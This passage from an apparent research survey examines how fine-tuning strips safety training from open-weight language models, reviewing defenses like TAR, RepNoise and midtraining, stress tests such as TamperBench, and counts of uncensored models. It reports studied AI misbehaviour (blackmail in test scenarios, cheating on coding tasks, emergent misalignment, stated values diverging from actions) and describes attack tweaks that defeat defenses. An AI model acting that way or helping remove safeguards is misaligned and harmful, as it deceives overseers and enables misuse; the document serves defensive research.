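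Guo and colleagues also found that the curvature associated with refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. This is weaker evidence because they estimate curvature from the gradients of refusal answers, which grow whenever refusals become less probable, so the increase may be a symptom of the damage. The ease of repair supports their account better, since a few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase cut attack success by 50% without any training.

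### Flatter minima before fine-tuning

A developer can prepare for later training without guessing its purpose, by choosing parameters that tolerate being moved. Watts, Li and colleagues, in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation. If pretraining has brought its loss close to a minimum and later training moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by about

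$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of that loss. Moving a distance of 0.02 in a direction with curvature 1,000 raises the loss by 0.2, but with curvature 100 it raises the loss by only 0.02.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat regions directly, by training the model to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights. A large learning rate has a similar effect indirectly. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ tends to settle where the largest curvature is about $2/\eta$, because it becomes unstable where the curvature is higher. A learning rate of 0.001 therefore limits the curvature to about 2,000, while a rate of 0.0001 allows about 20,000.

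Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20 million to 150 million parameters and fine-tuned them on code, math, music and other data. In one comparison on code, the pretraining loss rose by 0.5 with the standard optimizer and by 0.1 with SAM, at the same fine-tuning performance. Larger learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they left the pretraining loss slightly worse. SAM doubles the compute needed for each step, but using it only in the last phase of pretraining, as the learning rate falls, kept most of the benefit.

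These experiments measured how well the models still predicted general text, and did not test refusals. A flat pretraining loss protects dangerous knowledge along with everything else. The SAM models also reached a lower loss on the fine-tuning data, which would help a hostile trainer as much as an honest one. To protect refusals, a developer would need a flat minimum of the refusal loss. Even then, the damage grows with the square of the distance the parameters move, so moving them twice as far cancels a fourfold reduction in curvature. Guo and colleagues found a similar limit when they used a method related to SAM during harmless fine-tuning. It preserved refusals at first, but the protection weakened as the amount of data grew.

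### Safety training placed earlier or mixed in

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuned models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, an effect called elasticity. If so, good behavior should last longer when the model learns it early. Some developers therefore use midtraining, an extra stage between general pretraining and training for chat. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use this stage to train a model on synthetic documents about the rules its developer wants it to follow.

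De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested how well the results last. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had released, one with midtraining and one without, and fine-tuned both on harmless answers that the model had written itself. They measured how often the models chose seriously harmful actions in contrived scenarios. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the base model and the midtrained version had lost 39%, each in a single run.

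De la Fuente and Conmy also tried replay, which mixes general examples answered by the model itself into the alignment training. Replay from the start preserved both the good behavior and most of the model's score on a hard science test. When they added it only afterward, the score recovered but the behavior eroded. This suggests that a developer should keep safety examples in every later stage of training. In a small simulation in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), networks that had learned to obey a rule broke it 99.9% of the time after training that rewarded only task completion. With full replay of the earlier lessons, they broke it at most 0.01% of the time.

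Midtraining is much weaker if later data contradicts it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had models assign ships to fictional trade routes. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter of egalitarian rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, the rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

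### Whether good behavior survives reinforcement learning

Developers now do much of their capability training with reinforcement learning, and the evidence on how it affects earlier safety training is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. They then ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first been trained on constitutional documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout the reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents.

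OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test. The researchers midtrained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs choose the aligned action. A second model was midtrained on documents about misaligned choices, and a third saw neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

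The models still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In most of the chat tests, however, the aligned and misaligned documents led to similar behavior, and when the models were tested as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. Scores on every chat test except one about blackmail improved during the reinforcement learning.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) made safety training part of the reinforcement learning. They replaced 5% of the usual data with difficult conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit. Rewarding only general helpfulness in the same conversations gave no significant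 improvement, so the reward mattered more than the topics.

They then fine-tuned the model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far its scores fell, compared with a model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Drop without reinforcement learning | Drop with beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
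| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model still learned to give worse medical advice, but its bad behavior spread much less to other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not try the harmful fine-tuning on a model that had only the usual reinforcement learning, so they caution that any long run of reinforcement learning might limit the spread in this way.

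The hardest case is a reward that favors what the safety training forbids. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests phrased as math problems. After 60 steps with this reward, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the constitution-trained models to 60%. By 120 steps, the rates differed little. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%. A constitution without the rule against harm slowed the rise in harmful answers about as much, so the rule gave little protection.

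No well-meaning developer would choose that reward, but many have accidentally rewarded cheating on coding tasks. In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on tasks that allowed cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on one set of new coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat too. But on written tasks unlike those in the training, the constitution-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model. Their preference for certain cheeses, an arbitrary rule the researchers had included as a marker, also mostly survived. Their preference for American companies often eroded, even when nothing in the later training opposed it.

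### The choice of optimizer

So far, "later optimizer" has meant a whole training process, but the optimizer in the narrow sense, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how a model turns out. Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney reported this on LessWrong in July 2026. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly.

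The main experiment combined four sizes of Qwen3, four optimizers, four datasets known to cause the problem and two batch sizes. The rate of misalignment varied sevenfold between optimizers, from lowest with Muon to highest with Lion. Large differences remained at the same training loss, so they weren't just due to some optimizers learning the data better. Learning rate and batch size seemed to matter only through their effect on training loss. In a separate comparison of 12 models, size and model family made little difference above a billion parameters.

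Jason and colleagues trace part of the effect to how an optimizer spreads its changes across directions. An update with singular values 1, 0, 0 and 0 has the same total size as one with four values of 0.5, but it moves twice as far in its main direction. Adam and Lion produced concentrated updates, while Muon's were nearly even. Penalizing concentration made models trained with Adam and Lion much safer and left training loss almost unchanged. With Adam, it removed all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

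The explanation is incomplete. Even with the penalty, Lion fell well short of Muon. Plain gradient descent had the most concentrated updates, and the penalty made it worse, though its much higher training loss complicates the comparison. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, and they tried only a few optimizers, mostly with default settings. They also used only data known to cause misalignment, so the results don't show whether Muon would preserve refusals during harmless fine-tuning.

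Muon was also the weakest of the optimizers tested against PATCHER, but against SpecDef it was the best at relearning blocked knowledge. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could choose the optimizer that does the least damage, but people who download the weights can use any optimizer they like.

### Resistance also blocks repair

Developers have good reasons to retrain models, including to make them safer. When Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios that tempted it toward blackmail, sabotage or similar acts, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on thousands of examples of resisting such temptations only reduced this to 15%. Fine-tuning it instead on about 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas reduced it to about 1%. Neither approach would have worked if the model's weights had resisted all further training.

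A developer can keep an unprotected copy for such repairs, but other people have only the released weights. They might want to correct a fault that the developer has ignored, adapt the model to a small language or study how fine-tuning changes it. SpecDef would block all of these uses. The developer and the user may also disagree about what counts as a repair, as DeepSeek and Perplexity presumably did about censorship.

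A more selective defense has to distinguish harmful training from harmless training, and the content of the data is a poor indicator of which is which. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a moderation model flagged 0.6% of the ordinary instructions and none of the rewritten ones that weakened refusals.

Damaging and ordinary updates to the weights are also hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues measured each update's cosine similarity to an update from openly harmful data, with 1 meaning the same direction. The damaging update scored 0.14, only slightly more than the ordinary update's 0.11. The gap widened to 0.13 against 0.04 when they looked only at the 5% of weights where the damaging and ordinary updates differed most. But they could pick out those weights only because they already knew which update was damaging.

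Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model resisted prompts selectively. A prompt that encouraged bad medical advice lowered its average score by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the baseline, while a prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both about equally. It is harder to say whether a model can be similarly selective about fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change whatever makes it selective.

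### Careless trainers and hostile ones

In principle, a defense that stops every hostile trainer also stops careless ones, because a hostile trainer could deliberately use the same recipe. But designers simulate only a few kinds of attack, nearly always with harmful data. Circuit breaking, for example, failed quickly when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. Such failures are a good reason for TamperBench to test harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks.

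Defenses that react to harmful gradients, such as SEAM and Booster, don't specifically address harmless examples that wear down refusals. These examples don't directly trigger SEAM's loss of general ability, so the trainer could end up with a model that is still capable but less safe.

A well-meaning developer's training for coding or reasoning can also run far longer than the attacks TAR trains against, which last up to 64 steps. Filtering the pretraining data should withstand such training better, since someone who wants a customer-service bot has no reason to teach it virology. But the protein experiments showed that harmless training can undo part of a filter's effect.

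A careless trainer, unlike a hostile one, is willing to cooperate, and may accept a lower learning rate, mix in safety examples and test the model's refusals before using it. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) offers a method that the trainer applies during harmless fine-tuning. Across three models, the method lowered the average harmfulness score from 37.43 to 23.07 without hurting performance on the intended tasks. A hostile trainer would leave it out, so a designer who plans only for hostile trainers has no reason to provide it.

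## Stress tests of fine-tuning defenses, and who retrains released models

Most of the fine-tuning defenses described so far did well in their designers' own tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated two sets of those tests and got very different results.

Qi and colleagues chose TAR and RepNoise because the papers introducing them clearly described the kind of attacker each defense was meant to resist. The RepNoise paper reported that the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The version of the TAR paper they examined claimed resistance to fine-tuning runs of up to 5,000 steps and described tests with 28 attacks. They retested both defenses using the designers' released weights and, at first, the designers' own code.

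### Small changes that broke two defenses

RepNoise's test code presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At the two highest of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as undefended Llama 2.

They also repeated three attacks on a TAR model with blocked biology knowledge, again five times each. The original paper had reported that two attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on hazardous questions to about 45%. In the retest, each attack exceeded 60% in its best run, close to the accuracy of the undefended model.

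The original figures were genuine, since they fell within the range of the five new runs. But an attacker can retry a failed run with a different data order. If an attack works with 40% of data orders, trying five random ones gives a 92% chance of at least one success. Tamirisa and colleagues corrected a related problem with random seeds in their revised results, and they thank five of the retesters for discussions.

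When Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training code with a widely used program from Hugging Face, the attacks also became more reliable against both defenses, and RepNoise gave no visible protection.

With TAR, the attacker's loss had spiked in the first few steps because the gradients there were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. If so, the defense relied on the attacker's training being unstable at the start. Switching to a smoother, commonly used learning-rate schedule largely removed the spike and recovered most of the blocked knowledge. TAR's designers had rejected an earlier loss function because it produced a similar spike, so the problem had apparently returned in a different form.

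One failure involved no training. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the hazardous biology questions in the standard test format, the same as random guessing. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers. A later version didn't have this weakness but was too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Harmless training data also undid much of the protection. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely resumed answering harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its blocked knowledge after fine-tuning on biology text that its designers had wanted it to remember. Qi and colleagues conclude that the information had never left the weights. This conclusion is more certain for RepNoise than for TAR, because ordinary biology might help a model work out some of the hazardous answers.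 By contrast, fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not improve the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* on such questions.

Qi and colleagues see some value in such defenses but want narrower claims about them. They compare the defenses to household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes the rating to mean that the safe is unbreakable.

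### Claimed steps and confirmed steps

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that researchers often report that their defenses withstand harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In tests by outsiders, the best defenses have lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Part of this gap comes from the units, because one step usually covers many examples. At 32 examples per step, one pass through 10,000 examples takes 313 steps. But the claim for TAR was stated in steps, and the retest broke the defense in runs of 1,000 steps, a fifth of the claimed number.

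Designers' summaries of their tests can also hide failures. Qi and colleagues criticize the TAR paper for emphasizing good average results. If 25 of 28 attacks leave accuracy at 28% and the other three raise it to 65%, the average is only 32%. The TAR paper did report that a LoRA attack largely broke the defense, but its general claims did not emphasize this.

Data filtering has the longest reported resistance to fine-tuning, at about 10,000 steps. That figure also comes from a test by the method's own designers, who include Casper and O'Brien.

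### TamperBench's search for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench so researchers could compare defenses under the same conditions. They tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defense. They ran nine attacks on each model. Two used harmless training data, six used harmful data, and one disturbed the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For every pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, for a total of 7,560 trials.

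The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. From each set of 40 trials, they took the most harmful result in which the model's score on the MMLU-Pro exam fell by at most 10% of its starting value. This limit excludes models that comply with everything but can no longer do much. When the researchers ignored the limit and maximized harmfulness alone, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's exam score from 59% to 18%.

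Even with the limit, every model had at least one attack that pushed its harmfulness above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst case was between 0.86 and 0.90. The six attacks that used harmful data each averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, so an attacker wouldn't have to choose the method carefully. Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models somewhat harder to corrupt, but the post-trained Llama models became slightly more harmful than the untuned ones, apparently because they wrote better answers.

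A smaller test suggests that these results also apply to larger models. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Of the five models with an added defense, the TAR model did best. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model and about 0.10 for random guessing. About 8 points of the 27-point loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applied to each model's own starting score, so the attacked TAR model only had to score slightly above 0.16. TAR therefore left both attackers and honest users with a much less capable model.

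Under deliberate attacks, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without CRL, a variant of circuit breaking. After harmless fine-tuning, it was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without. Some defenses may therefore slightly limit the damage from careless fine-tuning even though they don't stop deliberate attacks.

### Defenses tuned for a weaker attack

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves, each to three models. Four of the defenses, including Booster and SDD, left average harmfulness under deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

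TamperBench's search found settings that made SDD models nearly as harmful as undefended ones while they lost at most 10% of their exam score. SDD relies on a collapse in general ability, which did not happen at those settings. The result is surprising because the SDD paper reported a harmfulness rate of 0% after harmful fine-tuning.

Several of these defenses assume a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues tested attacks with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They first searched for the strongest such attack on each undefended model. They then tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR against that attack, and searched for new attacks on the tuned defenses. Without that last search, a defense could have scored well just because it was tuned against one attack.

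Against the weaker attacker, tuned Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tested version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every tuned defense. Booster could therefore be useful for a fine-tuning service that limits the number of steps and screens out most harmful data, but not for weights that anyone can download.

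TamperBench probably understates what a determined attacker could do. It searches over settings for standard attacks, but it doesn't include attacks designed after studying each defense, as Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR was. It also tests only refusals, so its results don't apply to data filtering. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

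These tests all focus on training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that defenses built against fine-tuning can also fail against changes that involve no training.

### Who alters released models

Laboratory attacks show that safeguards can be removed, but not how many people want to remove them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports a search of Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. The search found 3,471 original altered models from January 2024 to early March 2026, published by at least 1,055 producers. Most producers (61%) had published only one, while 22 producers accounted for 31% of the models.

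Far more people can use an altered model than can make one. Other accounts had repackaged the originals 8,164 times, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers, and three accounts made 52% of these copies. So deleting an original from Hugging Face doesn't make the model unavailable. A company that runs its own model has more control. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, whereas nobody can recall the copies of gpt-oss, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

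After a tool that automated the work appeared in November 2025, the average rose from about 89 new altered models a month to about 338, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to a final total of more than 1,055.

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended altered models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or hacking. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and general chatbots were the most common type overall, at 37%. These counts are approximate. The researchers searched for models using keywords and a list of known producers, so they would have missed many whose makers didn't advertise the change. They also relied on GPT-5 to classify the models they found.

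The survey *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. Although it covers an earlier period, its count is much higher than 10a Labs' count of originals, perhaps partly because 10a Labs counted copies separately. The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads, but a few very popular ones raise this average, and download counts don't show what people did with the models.

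*Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center's pilot study of terrorist misuse, found almost no guardrails left in the altered open-weight models it tested, so someone who downloads an altered model can expect few refusals.

The surveys show that over a thousand people or groups removed safeguards from models and published the result, and that a few redistributors were enough to spread it. Because the major open-weight families usually come with ordinary safety training, the surveys don't show how well these producers would do against TAR or SEAM.

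### OpenAI's simulated attacker

A developer who can't prevent retraining can try to find out before release how dangerous the retrained model would be. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, with Wallace and colleagues acting as a well-funded attacker. They trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

For biology, they trained the model with a web browser on questions from public and internal collections. They also used o3 to put errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, so the model could practice finding them. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors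 in protocols.

The hacking training achieved little. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No version of the model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as managing time and sticking with a good approach, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these. Repeated attempts would have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model could solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each.

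The study also provides evidence on filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini. When Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing nearly every hazardous document. But it does mean we can infer little about what a model has learned from a developer's statement that it reduced such data.

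The simulated attacker had OpenAI's best reinforcement-learning methods, which made it stronger in some ways than a real one would probably be. It was weaker in other ways, because Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple tools and did not try to teach the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not retrain the other open-weight models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens their conclusion that it added little risk.

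Wallace and colleagues say that a comparison with existing open-weight models was among the results that contributed to the release of gpt-oss in August 2025. It is the least reassuring of those results, because if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total risk can become large without any single release standing out. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say that developers should also consider the absolute risk. They expect that future releases will need new methods to stop people from tuning models for certain tasks, and cite TAR and Booster as examples.

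Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model with reported tests of this kind before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed.

### Thinking Machines' staged release

Thinking Machines also reported a worst-case fine-tuning study in July 2026. Before releasing its Inkling models, the company tested their safety internally, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their most dangerous abilities. *Inkling-NVFP4*, a download page for one version, mentions variants with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do without safeguards. Like OpenAI, the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add much risk beyond that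 of existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would be unusually easy to adapt for harmful purposes. The question is particularly relevant to the company because it runs a fine-tuning service, Tinker, and its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes fine-tuning as one reason for releasing the weights. This also gives the company a commercial interest in the answer.

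For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A developer might first offer the model through a monitored service, then allow fine-tuning on its own servers or give access to vetted defenders, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. At each stage the company would choose the most open option that seems safe. A model that is too risky today could become acceptable once other organizations have improved their defenses.

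Offering hosted fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights lets a developer observe how people retrain the model. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data at this stage, since the aim is to see how people would misuse the weights. But attackers who expect the weights to be released soon can wait, in which case the developer will see mostly honest users and impatient attackers.

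Thinking Machines only partly staged the release of Inkling. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company released the larger model's full weights immediately but held back those of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing. The larger model came out on July 15, and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists July 30 for the smaller one. Two weeks may be enough to finish a set of tests, but it is very little time to learn how outsiders use a model. The company says that neither model is among the most capable, so a short process may have been reasonable.

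### How realistic the designers' assumptions are

A limit on the number of steps is realistic only if steps are expensive, and they are cheap for the small models that researchers usually test. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $200. That is four times the estimate from the protein study, but almost anyone could still afford it.

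The post also considers how quickly such a barrier would erode. Suppose an attacker has a budget of $B$ and the cost of an attack falls by a factor of $r$ each year. A safeguard that should stay too expensive to remove for $t$ years must then cost at least the following to remove today:

$$B\,r^{t}$$

For an attacker with $10,000 and a period of three years, the required cost is about $27,000 if only hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.4 a year. If algorithms also keep improving at the rate the research group Epoch AI estimates, the yearly factor is 4.2 and the required cost is about $740,000. The higher figure may be too pessimistic, because algorithms that make it cheaper to train new models don't necessarily make it cheaper to fine-tune an old one. But an attacker could use those algorithms to train a new model and ignore the protected one.

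The number of training steps needed to remove a safeguard could be a better barrier in larger models. The post assumes that the cost of removing a safeguard grows in proportion to $N^k$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, but it has no measurements of $k$. The computation needed to retrain the filtered protein models suggests a $k$ between 1.16 and 1.48.

If language models followed the same pattern, the $200 attack on a model with 7 billion parameters would cost roughly $40,000 to $180,000 on one with 700 billion. This estimate applies only to filtered knowledge. The result for Llama-3-70B suggests that refusals are no harder to remove from large models than from small ones.

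Designers have even less reason to assume fixed settings. At $20 per run, the 40 trials that TamperBench allowed for each attack would cost $800. Qi and colleagues needed only five runs for some of their results. Tests of a defense should therefore include several data orders, learning rates and schedules, and report the worst result as well as the average.

Defenders also can't safely assume that an attacker will change only certain parameters. In TamperBench, harmful fine-tuning of all parameters led to an average harmfulness of 0.82, and LoRA to 0.81. LoRA takes less memory, so an attacker with limited hardware might choose it.

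Whether a lack of data would stop an attacker depends on what the safeguard protects. Removing refusals takes very little data, as the ten-example result showed, but specialized knowledge is harder to restore. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would probably have. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is, but the assumption that a lack of data would hinder attackers has more support than any other assumption about fine-tuning.

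Most people lack the skill to design an attack, but they don't need it if someone else has published an altered model or an automated tool. The forum post adds that AI agents are getting better at the engineering involved. Lack of skill is more likely to stop people from adding new abilities to a model, since even OpenAI's researchers could barely improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. That result may not hold for newer models, which start with much greater general ability.

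A designer should also expect later trainers to adapt. 10a Labs found no models made with the new automated tool in October 2025, but found 132 in November, more than half of that month's new altered models. A method that defeats a new defense could spread just as quickly, and the developer could not update copies people had already downloaded.
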